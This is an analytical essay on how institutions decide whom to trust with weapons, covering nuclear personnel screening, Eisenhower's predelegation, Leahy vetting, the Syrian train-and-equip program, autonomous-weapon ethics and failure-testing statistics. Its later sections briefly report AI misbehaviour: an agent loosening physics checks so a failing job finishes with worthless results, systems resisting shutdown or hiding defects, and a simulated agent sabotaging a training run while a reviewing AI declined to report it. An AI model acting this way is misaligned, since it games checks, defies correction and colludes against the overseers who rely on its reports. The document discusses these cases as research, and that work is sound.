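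The program's main advantage over a single screening is that it keeps collecting evidence. Supervisors and medical staff watch for signs such as heavy drinking or a mental health crisis, and a commander who is unsure can suspend someone before deciding whether to decertify him. According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), a decertified person can return if the reason for the decision no longer exists, he meets the current standards, and the head of the military service or other defense component approves. People whose background investigation is out of date can start work under an interim certification while a new investigation is under way, but the program limits their duties to make up for the missing information.

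Given the base rates, most of the people commanders suspend are probably harmless. These false alarms are easier to defend around warheads than in ordinary recruitment, because the possible loss is much larger. A 2% chance that a technician is dangerous is reason enough to keep him away from a warhead for a month, though the same chance may not justify ending a rifleman's career. Suspended people can also be reinstated, so a false alarm does them less harm.

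The Department of Defense (2015) has a standard format for an annual status report on the program. But even a complete count of decertifications would be hard to interpret. A high number could mean that commanders are vigilant or that earlier screening let too many unsuitable people through, and no count can include the people whose problems went unnoticed. The program may also make problems harder to detect, because someone who knows he may lose his position if he admits to depression has a reason not to mention it.

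The two-person rule reduces risk without relying on this evidence. It requires at least two authorized people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong. If 1 authorized person in 1,000 were dangerous and the services paired people at random, both members would be dangerous in only one pair in a million.

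The figure is too optimistic because people who work together influence each other. One may threaten his partner, deceive him or earn so much of his trust that he stops checking. If a dangerous person could get one partner in twenty to go along, the chance per pair would be about 1 in 10,000. The rule also gives no protection when both members believe the same false report, since neither sees anything wrong.

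### Eisenhower's advance authorization

The two-person rule and the reliability program are meant to stop people from using nuclear weapons without an order. President Eisenhower also had to plan for a Soviet attack that killed him or cut him off before he could give one. He authorized commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, a practice called predelegation.

James Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates the first authorization, for defense against air attack, to April 1956. Eisenhower approved a broader one in May 1957, and his officials then spent more than two years drafting the instructions to commanders. William Burr (2001), the historian who edited the declassified papers for the National Security Archive, a research institute, describes how Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower objected that letting a "local commander"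 decide "would be getting pretty far out," though he accepted that the need for speed might require greater delegation. In November 1959 he asked the deputy secretary of defense to meet the commanders in person and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the instructions.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* is the version for the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. It presents the authority as an emergency measure. A commander may use it only when there is clearly no time for the president or his successor to decide, and it ends as soon as the commander can reach one of them. The commander must also make sure that he does not assume it "through accident or misinformation."

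The clearest outline of the limits is *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), a one-page memo to President Johnson from his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. It covers the instructions Johnson had approved that March, which were essentially Eisenhower's.

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
|---|---|---|
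| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not if the delay would prevent him from stopping it | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US has taken place | Yes, by every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, by every effort consistent with preserving his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

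Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least damage. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was "a very much less serious matter" when it would hit only military forces. In Coleman's terms, the presidents could not learn how likely a general facing nuclear war was to be trustworthy (p), so they let him decide alone only where the potential loss (L) was comparatively small. The comparison is imperfect because even a nuclear explosion over the ocean could have led the Soviet Union to respond with more nuclear strikes.

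The presidents had some evidence of the commanders' judgment, because the instructions went to a handful of the most senior officers, whom the services had promoted and watched for decades. At a meeting in December 1958, according to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower was concerned that these commanders should not pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, without his specific approval. Burr writes that Eisenhower was very confident they would not overstep the instructions. But no general had ever had to decide whether to start or answer a nuclear war, so even a perfect career was only indirect evidence of how he would decide.

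The limits also had gaps. Burr points out that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun American troops in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* requires the commander to use every available means to find out whether an attack has occurred, and allows him to assume an attack on the United States only once he has established that communications are impossible. This guards against haste, but communications can also fail for other reasons, such as a technical fault, so he could have struggled to tell whether an attack had occurred.

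The main argument for letting commanders retaliate without the president was that an enemy who could disarm the United States by killing one man would have a reason to try. A surprise attack would gain much less if commanders could retaliate on their own. Eisenhower also thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves, and Burr thinks this belief enabled him to tolerate the dangers of predelegation. If Eisenhower was right, the commanders would probably never have to use their authority.

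Eisenhower's secrecy about the arrangement is hard to reconcile with deterrence, because an enemy cannot be deterred by something it doesn't know about. Soviet planners may have guessed that such an arrangement existed, but they could have guessed this even if it didn't. The secrecy makes more sense if the purpose was to preserve the ability to fight after communications failed. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, also worried that allied governments would try to restrict nuclear weapons on their soil, or even expel US forces, if they learned of the instructions. The political scientist Peter Roman first asked why civilian leaders gave up so much control and accepted the added danger, and Burr still considers the question open. The practice also outlasted the emergency that produced it. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted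 unnamed sources in 1998 who said that some elements of it still existed.

### Vetting foreign forces

A government that arms a foreign army has less control over it than over its own. Someone else selects, trains and commands the soldiers, and the government's own courts usually cannot punish them. The United States tries to make up for this with the Leahy laws, one covering State Department aid and the other covering Defense Department aid. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the State Department's law bars assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if the secretary of state has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture. The secretary can make an exception if the foreign government is taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice.

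According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights*, staff at the US embassy in the country concerned first carry out consular, political, security and human rights checks and assess how credible any accusation is, and officials in Washington then examine most cases further. Congress gave $20 million for this work in fiscal year 2024. Nepyork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*, which covers the State Department's annual report, reports that officials completed 227,571 cases that year and approved 222,358, or nearly 98%. They rejected 96 on human rights grounds, about 1 in 2,400, and suspended another 1,383 for further review.

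The rejection rate could be this low for several reasons. Few of the units may have committed abuses. Embassies may not have proposed units they expected to fail, in which case the law has an effect that the rejection statistics miss. Or nobody may have collected credible information about units in remote places where witnesses are afraid to talk. Under the law, a unit passes if there is no information against it, so passing is strong evidence of a clean record only where abuses tend to come to light.

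Vetting also looks at a unit's past conduct, and units change. Human Rights First's *Transparency in the Leahy Laws* describes a unit that reportedly kept receiving assistance until its government disbanded it in 2018. Several of its officers moved to a new unit, which later received US support too. The organization also complains that the Defense Department doesn't have to publish its vetting results, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often this happens.

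The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Monthly Update* (2024) reports that officials sometimes cannot vet the recipients of aid before delivery because they do not know which units will ultimately get it. The foreign government then has to agree in writing not to pass the aid to ineligible units. In September 2024 there were 22 such agreements, including with Israel and Ukraine. These agreements shift the vetting to the recipient government, which knows its own units much better than an American embassy does but has less reason to exclude one that fights well.

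### Training and equipping Syrian rebels

In 2014 Congress authorized the Pentagon to train and arm Syrian rebels against the Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Syria and Iraq. Congress set a separate vetting test for the rebels, which required the Pentagon, at a minimum, to assess each group and individual for ties to terrorist organizations, militias allied with the Syrian government, and groups associated with Iran.

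The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Combined Joint Interagency Task Force-Syria Vetting Process* (2015) found that the procedures met this legal standard, though it recommended more analysts for the screening cell, among other changes. Recruits also signed a pledge in Arabic to fight only combatants, treat prisoners humanely and ask if they were uncertain about the rules. They accepted that they could face discipline or expulsion if they broke it. A pledge creates the kind of commitment that Hawley's theory of trust depends on, but it is weak evidence of how a recruit will behave, because someone who intends to break it can still sign it.

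The inspector general signed the evaluation on September 15, 2015. The next day General Lloyd Austin, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, told the Senate that "four or five" of the program's fighters were still fighting in Syria. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. commander says only 4 or 5 Pentagon-trained fighters in Syria* (2015) reports that the Pentagon had hoped to train 5,400 a year. The first group of 54 entered northern Syria in July after a six-week course. Al Nusra Front, an Al Qaeda affiliate, attacked them, and most were killed, captured or scattered.

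A defense official told the same hearing that the Pentagon had between 100 and 120 more fighters in training. Defense News' *Was Syrian Train-and-Equip Effort Always a Mission Impossible* (2015) reports that 75 new fighters crossed into Syria a few days later. On September 21 and 22, one of their commanders gave six pickup trucks and some ammunition to a man the Americans suspected of acting for Al Nusra, apparently in return for safe passage. The trucks and ammunition made up about a quarter of the unit's equipment, according to *Reports of New Syrian Force Equipment Being Provided to Al Nusra Front* (2015), a statement by Austin's command, CENTCOM.

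Earlier that week the command had denied Al Nusra's claim that the fighters had handed over all their weapons. It had good reason to doubt the photograph Al Nusra posted, which was old, but it also relied on the fighters' own report that all their equipment was under control. The command learned the truth only when the unit chose to report it, so its supervision at this distance depended on the fighters' honesty.

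The vetting was not obviously at fault. The Pentagon had checked for ties to extremists, and nothing suggests that the commander gave up his trucks out of sympathy for Al Nusra. He was leading a small force through territory where a stronger enemy had destroyed the previous one, and the exchange may have been sensible from his point of view, since it probably kept his men alive. To predict it, the Pentagon would have needed to ask what he would do if he had to choose between its equipment and his fighters. A background check is a poor way to find out, but the Pentagon could have foreseen without one that a few dozen men with pickup trucks might face that choice.

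The Pentagon paused the program the following month. It had spent $384 million of the $500 million available and trained 180 fighters, of whom 145 were still active. The spending came to about $2.1 million per graduate, and a newspaper's estimate of $2 million per fighter caused an outcry. The command replied, in the Washington Examiner's *Military*, that training had cost only $5.4 million, or about $30,000 per graduate, and that the rest had paid for weapons and ammunition, which it still had and was now giving to other groups. Both calculations are correct. Time (2015) reports that only 95 of the fighters were in Syria at that point.

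Under the new plan, the United States vetted the leaders of existing rebel groups and dropped weapons to them from the air. This let it arm more fighters, but it knew less about the people who would carry the weapons. The supply grew much larger, and the Pentagon requested $715.8 million for weapons, vehicles and other equipment for 2017 and 2018, according to the DoD Inspector General. Military Times' *US military did not properly store or account for nearly $715 million* (2020) describes a later audit, which found that officials kept no central list of equipment for their Syrian partners and stored about 4,100 weapons outdoors in shipping containers. Without a list, nobody can be confident about what is missing, let alone recover it. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026) records that the last American base in Syria closed in mid-April 2026, after the Syrian government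 had captured the northeast of the country. American officers can therefore no longer watch their former partners from nearby.

### Evidence, limits and necessity

Police screening, the Personnel Reliability Program and the promotion of senior commanders all rely on evidence about the person, but none of them verifies the person's judgment. The evidence is strongest in the reliability program, because supervisors keep collecting it and commanders can act on it the same day. Leahy vetting does not verify judgment either. Its evidence concerns a unit's past and is often just an absence of bad reports.

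The two-person rule and the restricted targets in the nuclear instructions both limit use, but the target restrictions existed only on paper, so they depended on the judgment of the person they were supposed to restrain. A general who had lost contact with Washington could have ignored the list of permitted targets, and no one above him could have stopped him. A technician who wants to break the two-person rule, by contrast, has another person standing next to him.

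Necessity does a different job in the argument, and Coleman's inequality can show what it is. Coleman assumed that declining to place trust costs nothing. Suppose instead that declining causes a loss N, such as a defeat that the weapon would have prevented. Handing over the weapon is then better than refusing when

pG − (1 − p)L > −N, or, after rearranging, p > (L − N)/(L + G).

If L is 9 times G, a loss from refusing (N) of 5 times G lowers the threshold for p from 0.9 to 0.4. Once N is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the formula justifies arming anyone. A claim of necessity therefore lowers, and if large enough removes, the standard that an agent has to meet, without making the agent any more trustworthy.

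Advocates of a handover have every reason to exaggerate its necessity (N), so it is important to ask them for evidence. The case for the Syrian program rested mostly on necessity, since the vetting covered only part of what mattered and the Americans could neither supervise the fighters nor recover their trucks. But the Pentagon dropped the program within a year and found other groups to arm, which suggests that refusing to send those fighters would have done less harm than the program's defenders assumed. Delivering aid to recipients whom nobody has identified needs a similar defense, and its strength depends on how urgently the recipient government needs the weapons and whether it keeps its written promise.

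The case for predelegation is stronger because a nuclear attack could have cut off the president and left no time to find a better arrangement. But Washington had created part of the urgency itself. Its plans for Europe relied on using nuclear weapons early, so a commander who could not reach the president would have lost his main means of defense under those plans. Few people could challenge this reasoning because most did not know the instructions existed. When Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 presidential campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had this authority, and he did not correct the record after Bundy advised him to make a statement.

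## Should more be asked of a machine than of a soldier?

Armies arm recruits whose judgment nobody has verified, so a developer of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why anyone should demand more of a machine. This section calls this the parity argument.

Premise 1: Human decisions are opaque, because nobody can follow how a person gets from what he sees to what he does.

Premise 2: Armies nevertheless arm people on the strength of their training and record, and are often right to do so.

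Premise 3: Some machine has, or will have, a record at least as good as a soldier's in the same job.

Premise 4: No other difference between the soldier and the machine justifies stricter terms for the machine.

Conclusion: An army that may arm the soldier may arm the machine on the same terms.

### People are opaque too

The case for Premise 1 comes mostly from civilian life. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, discuss software that helps officials and banks decide on bail, parole and loans. Critics complain that nobody can inspect how it reaches its results. Zerilli and colleagues reply that nobody can inspect how a loan officer reaches his decisions either. He may turn a man down largely because the man is unshaven and badly dressed, then give a respectable financial reason and sincerely believe it.

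Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behavior through physics, through the design of a mechanism, and through beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday night because she spent too much last week and is saving for a house, everyone accepts that explanation, although it leaves out her brain. Human officials have never had to offer more. Yet in 2018 a House of Lords committee opposed any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues regard this as a double standard that could keep good systems out of the places that need them most. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think the double standard arises because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

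None of this concerns weapons, and a killing, unlike a loan refusal, cannot be appealed. Even so, opacity alone cannot be the objection to arming a machine, because the same objection would disarm every soldier. An army could still examine a machine more closely than a recruit without treating anyone unfairly, since a recruit has a right to keep some of his thoughts to himself and a machine does not. If the standard for machines is too strict, the people with a complaint are the civilians whom a better machine would have spared.

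### Frightened soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, predicts that machines will behave better than soldiers. His main reason is that a robot does not have to protect itself. If it cannot tell whether a man is armed, it can wait and risk being shot. It also has no anger or fear to cloud its decisions, and it can combine readings from more sensors than a person could follow. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect. He thinks this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

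Arkin uses a 2006 Surgeon General's Office survey of American soldiers and Marines in Iraq for the human side of the comparison. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, which meant needlessly damaging their property or hitting or kicking them. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of each group wanted to treat all of them as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

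These answers are alarming, and the true rate of mistreatment may well be higher, since few people readily admit to it. They show that soldiers often fall short, but not that a machine would do better. Arkin himself lists software that can tell combatants from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining." Vision software has improved a great deal since he wrote, around 2010. But whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb or planting a tree depends on his intent, which better cameras can only partly reveal.

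The survey also makes the human standard look more fixed than it is. More than a quarter of the soldiers and a third of the Marines did not agree that their sergeants and officers had made clear that they must not mistreat civilians. An army could improve on that with little effort by giving clearer orders. A fair comparison would be between the machine and properly led soldiers.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that if such weapons reliably kept the laws of war, armies would have strong moral reasons to use them, not merely permission, partly because fewer soldiers would come home with psychological injuries. That is hard to deny, but the condition that the weapons reliably keep the laws of war is Premise 3 again, and the rest of the dispute is about what would follow if that premise were granted.

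### What people already know about people

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Scott Hill grants, for the sake of argument, that humans are as opaque as machines. He thinks this settles nothing, because what matters is what an opaque process might produce. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments and work in much the same way in everyone, whereas AI systems change fast and are trained on different data for different purposes. His extreme example is an AI that turns the universe into paper clips by following its instructions in a strange way, which no human official would do, however little anyone understands the brain.

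If a recruit training for checkpoint duty can tell a woman carrying a baby from a man carrying a rifle in a dozen exercises, he can also do it in snow, or when the baby is wrapped in camouflage cloth, so instructors don't test him on those cases. A vision program that passed the same exercises might still fail in those conditions, so it should be tested on them.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this background knowledge is worth. Suppose 100,000 earlier recruits passed the same 20 exercises, and 99,900 of them went on to pass a harder one. A new recruit who passes the 20 resembles those people, so his chance of passing the harder exercise is about 99.9%. A new kind of machine that passes the 20 resembles nobody. Suppose someone starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and generously assumes that the next exercise is no harder. By a rule that goes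 back to the mathematician Laplace, he should put the machine's chance at

(20 + 1) / (20 + 2) ≈ 95%.

The machine would need 998 passes in a row to reach 99.9% confidence. Asking it for a longer record than a soldier's is not a double standard, because the army wants the same confidence in both.

A defender of parity can reasonably reply that the machine can do the 998 exercises. A developer can run thousands of simulated ones over a weekend, though how much those prove is a separate question. Copies of a fixed program are also more alike than any two recruits, so what testers learn about one copy applies to the rest. And people predict each other less well than they think. The officers who trained the soldiers in Arkin's survey presumably did not expect one in ten to mistreat civilians. Seumas Miller adds that, under some restricted conditions, unpredictability need not rule out even weapons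 that keep learning.

Better machines could remove this reply to the parity argument more easily than the others. Hill himself says the difference might disappear if one kind of opaque AI changed as slowly as people do and long observation had shown it to be as predictable. But improvement can also get in the way, because each time developers replace the software with a better version, some of the experience with the old one no longer applies.

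### Who answers for a machine's killings?

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers whether a court should try the designers, the commander or the machine instead, and rejects all three. He argues that the designers built the system to learn for itself, so they could neither control nor predict what it did. The commander did not order the bombing, and an officer does not answer for a subordinate's disobedience. A court cannot punish the machine, because it has no desires to frustrate and cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that such weapons create a responsibility gap, in which a crime has taken place but nobody can be held responsible for it. He holds that a just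 war requires somebody who can answer for each killing, so he would reject these weapons even if they rarely made mistakes.

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, deny that there is such a gap. Sparrow had compared such robots to child soldiers, who are also too independent to count as tools and not competent enough to blame. Simpson and Müller use the comparison against him. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that he is responsible for the deaths they caused. Anyone who arms an agent that is unfit to use a weapon is negligent and responsible for the result.

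They use engineering to explain who is to blame when a machine that is fit to use a weapon still kills the wrong person. Every bridge has a tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must meet. If a bridge collapses because a driver took a 7-ton truck over its 5-ton limit, the driver is to blame, and if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if it falls in a flood of a sort that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because making it strong enough would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere. For a weapon, a public authority would set the required reliability, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions of use. Some wrongful deaths would still be nobody's fault, as with the rare side effects of a useful drug.

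Drivers choose to cross a bridge and benefit from it, while villagers near a battle have not agreed to a robot's errors. Simpson and Müller reply that using the robot can still be in the villagers' interest. To show when, they adapt an example by the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death and a government can choose among policies.

| Policy | Who bears what risk | Expected deaths |
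|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | All 20 million: 1 in 500,000 | 40 |
| E | All 20 million: 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| F | 19 million: 1 in 19 million; 1 million: 1 in 100,000 | 11 |
| G | 10 million: none; 10 million: 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| H | All 20 million: 1 in 2 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before for the benefit of everyone else. Under G, nobody loses, though some people gain more than others. Using robots could work like G, since the soldiers they replace would face no risk and the villagers would face less than before. Policy H would be fairer still, but it has no equivalent in war because an army that sends robots cannot share the remaining risk equally. Simpson and Müller therefore require the risk to noncombatants to be both lower than an all-human army would pose and as low as the technology allows.

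These conditions are stricter than parity, which would let an army use a robot no better than its soldiers. Whether a weapon meets them depends on whether one counts the risk per attack or the total risk. If each robot attack is half as dangerous to bystanders as an attack by soldiers, but the army launches three times as many because robots are cheap, the villagers' risk goes up by half. Nobody would have sent a platoon to a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, 14 km behind the front. A government that looks only at the error rate per attack will miss the risk added by the extra attacks.

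DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, thinks that accountability restrains people before they act as well as assigning blame afterward. He works at Los Alamos National Laboratory and writes about AI agents that run scientific computing jobs, not about weapons. An agent that has to rescue a simulation that keeps crashing can loosen the settings that check the physics, so that the job finishes but the result is worthless. A scientist tempted to do this knows that it could end his career, and the thought may stop him. The agent has no career to lose, and although its owners may pay for the damage and engineers may retrain it, nothing was at stake for the agent when it chose. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

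The pressure on people is often weak, as he admits, and the Marines' answers about reporting comrades support this. Punishment also deters only some failures. It can restrain a soldier who wants revenge, a motive Arkin's robots would lack, but it can't make a tired soldier see better in the dark. A targeting program that mistakes a water heater for a propane tank has the same sort of problem as the tired soldier. The asymmetry matters much more for a system that pursues a goal flexibly, such as a drone that was rewarded in training for every vehicle destroyed and that can find its own ways around a safeguard.

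Developers could try to give machines something to lose. DeBardeleben warns against this, because a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. He would rather have a separate process approve what the system proposes. Greater reliability would make deterrence less necessary, but a government would still have to decide who answers for the remaining failures. It could decide that now for the machines it already has.

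Müller, in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, claims that these weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. This is partly plausible, because a machine can store what its sensors recorded and has no comrades to protect, but someone outside the unit has to obtain the recording. According to the Blog of the APA, blame for a machine's mistakes would fall sometimes on the operator and sometimes on a defense contractor, with the advantage that young soldiers would carry less of it. For the people on the ground, though, this could mean that each person's share of the blame becomes too small to make anyone careful.

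### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different objection in 2015. They argued that a soldier can hold his fire because the figure on the roof is a child, whereas a machine that holds fire when its software classifies the figure as a child does not do so for the child's sake, or for any reason at all. In their view, its decisions would be morally deficient in this respect even if they always matched a good soldier's. They compare the machine to a sociopath who joins the army and feels nothing about the people he harms. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to war even if he kept every rule.

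The unease is real, but armies rarely act on it. They take recruits who join for the pay, and they are satisfied with a soldier who spares prisoners only because he fears a court-martial. Acting on the objection could also mean more deaths. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and machines would kill five, an army that sends soldiers because they can act for moral reasons lets five more people die. Purves and his coauthors can accept this, because a decision can be deficient in one respect and still be the best one available. But then the lack of moral reasons is only one drawback among several, and a large enough gain in accuracy would outweigh it.

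Dombrovszki's *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* maintains that almost every argument against these weapons works equally well against self-driving cars, which few philosophers want to ban. Such a car also acts without moral reasons when it brakes. A critic can answer that nobody builds a car to kill, and that reasons matter most in the decision to kill someone. Leveringhaus reviews three arguments, including the argument that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency, and finds that some of the three fail to distinguish these weapons from older ones. A cruise missile has no reasons, but the officer who picks its target does. It is hard to say how much of the decision the officer can leave to the machine before the officer's reasons no longer apply to it.

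Conscience may also have effects that a record of past missions does not capture. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers of the Second World War. Only 15% had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had the chance. Arkin presents this figure, which historians have disputed, as a sign of how hard it is to turn men into fighters. But reluctance to shoot also protects civilians when a government orders its army to fire on a crowd. A machine would fire unless somebody had programmed it to refuse, and the government giving the order may well own the software.

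A better record would not answer the argument by Purves and his coauthors, which already assumes a perfect one. Only a machine that could understand and care about moral reasons would answer it. Such a machine would probably be a moral agent whose own life mattered, as Sparrow observed of machines that could truly be punished, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would not reduce the loss of life.

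### Dogs and their handlers

Armies already use dogs, which have no moral reasons and never stand trial. Wood proposes that soldiers treat opaque AI systems the same way and think of themselves as handlers rather than users. A dog is opaque too. It can learn complicated tasks and usually does what it has learned, but it can also do something else without warning. Two Labradors, one trained for hunting and the other as a guide dog, may both fetch on command, but the hunting dog will charge straight at the object, while the guide dog will first make sure its owner is safe.

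The comparison explains quite well why Sparrow's commander has no excuse. Nobody excuses a handler because his dog acted on its own, since allowing for this is a large part of his job. Wood wants the same rule for AI. An officer may order a handler to use an armed system for a task, but the handler must judge whether its use would be lawful in that place, and must stop the strike if it would not. To judge this, he should take part in the system's training, try to trick it into mistakes, and be there when technicians repair it. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* supports this with the point that a system's reliability depends partly on who uses it.

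The weakness of this approach is that the handler may be unable to foresee or prevent what the weapon does. A dog's handler is usually near enough to call it back, but the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, so any handling ended at launch. A handler could also become a scapegoat for a fault that an engineer left in the software months earlier. Simpson and Müller's division of responsibility among regulators, engineers and commanders deals with such cases better, and an army could adopt it and still have handlers.

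Wood lists several limits to the comparison between dogs and machines. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, while a machine goes wrong because of programming errors, enemy jamming or corrupted training data, so its handler has to watch for different signs. A machine's mistake may also point to a defect in the whole system, while a dog's is usually specific to one situation. Armies want machines to be expendable, but soldiers' attachment to them interferes with this. Wood mentions a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. Finally, unlike a bad dog's behavior, one system's failure can spread through a network to a great many weapons.

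### When copies fail together

The parity argument compares one soldier with one machine, but armies use both by the thousand. At that scale, the risks can be very unequal even if a soldier and a machine have equal records individually.

Suppose each of 1,000 soldiers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong people during a campaign. Suppose also that 1,000 copies of a machine share a flaw that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing up during the campaign, either in all of them or in none.

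| | 1,000 soldiers | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all fail | 1 in 10^3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Real forces lie somewhere between these extremes. If p is each agent's chance of failing, n the number of agents, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

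np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the number of failures spreads around its average. It is about 1 for the soldiers (ρ = 0) and about 32 for the copies (ρ = 1). Even a correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 7.

The copies look safer until they fail, because they have a spotless record in 999 campaigns out of 1,000, while the soldiers usually produce at least one incident. A general who compares the two records will prefer the machines, but he may learn little more from the clean record of 1,000 copies than from the record of one. Simpson and Müller's two conditions do not reveal the problem either, because the average is the same in both cases and a villager's own risk can therefore be the same.

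Whether this matters depends on how harm adds up. If 1,000 wrongful attacks were 1,000 times as bad as one, the expected harm would be equal, and an army that cared only about expected harm could ignore the difference. But one soldier who fires across a border causes a diplomatic incident, while 1,000 drones that do so in the same hour may start a war.

Soldiers do not fail independently either, because they share orders, propaganda and grief over the same dead friends. In 1968 American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. But some of the men refused to shoot, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and had them flown out. Identical copies of an AI system that saw the same scene would all have acted the same way, so none would have opposed the others as Thompson did.

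Copies of the same software do not always fail together. A flaw that appears only when a tanker truck stands at an odd angle will affect only the few drones that encounter such a truck. The dangerous causes are those that affect every copy at once, such as a faulty update, the first snow of the winter, or an enemy who finds a pattern that fools the software and paints it on all his equipment. Copies also have an advantage over soldiers, because engineers who find a flaw can correct it in every copy, whereas a lesson one soldier learns stays with him.

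An army can reduce the danger by mixing designs. With two independent designs and 500 copies of each, the chance that all 1,000 fail falls to 1 in a million, although the chance that at least 500 fail is about 1 in 500. But the designs have to be truly different, and DeBardeleben points out that models with similar training data and methods share many of their weaknesses. He describes a simulation by the AI company Anthropic in which an AI agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. A second AI, assigned to review the agent's conduct, did not report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

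Greater reliability alone does not solve the problem. If developers made the machine ten times as reliable as a soldier, the average would fall to one failure in ten campaigns, but the chance of ten or more failures in a single campaign would be 1 in 10,000, still about 900 times as high as for the soldiers. To get the lower average without this risk, an army has to buy designs that have little in common or arm far fewer copies at any one time.

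## What can tests and explanations show about a system's judgment?

A developer can estimate how often a weapon attacks the wrong people by running it through many trials and counting its mistakes. This works well when mistakes are common. If a targeting program makes a mistake in a fraction q of cases, the chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − q)^n. A program with a 1% mistake rate has a 0.99^50 ≈ 61% chance of completing 50 trials without a mistake, so 50 clean trials are weak evidence that a program's mistake rate is below 1%.

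### How many clean trials are enough?

To rule out a particular failure rate, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with that rate would rarely achieve it. Statisticians usually take "rarely" to mean 5% of the time, so the tester solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − q) is very close to −q when q is small,

q ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

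To show that a weapon's rate of wrongful engagements is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without one. An army that used the weapon 100,000 times at that rate should still expect 10 wrongful engagements. A single wrongful engagement during testing raises the number of trials needed to about 47,000. Even a weapon with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of at least one wrongful engagement in 30,000 trials.

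Under Coleman's inequality, a handover is worthwhile only if the failure rate is below G/(L + G), where L is the possible loss and G is the possible gain. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this limit takes about 3(1 + L/G) trials without a failure. The developer therefore needs about 30 trials if the loss is 9 times the gain, and about 3,000 if it is 999 times the gain.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial an hour, day and night |
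|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

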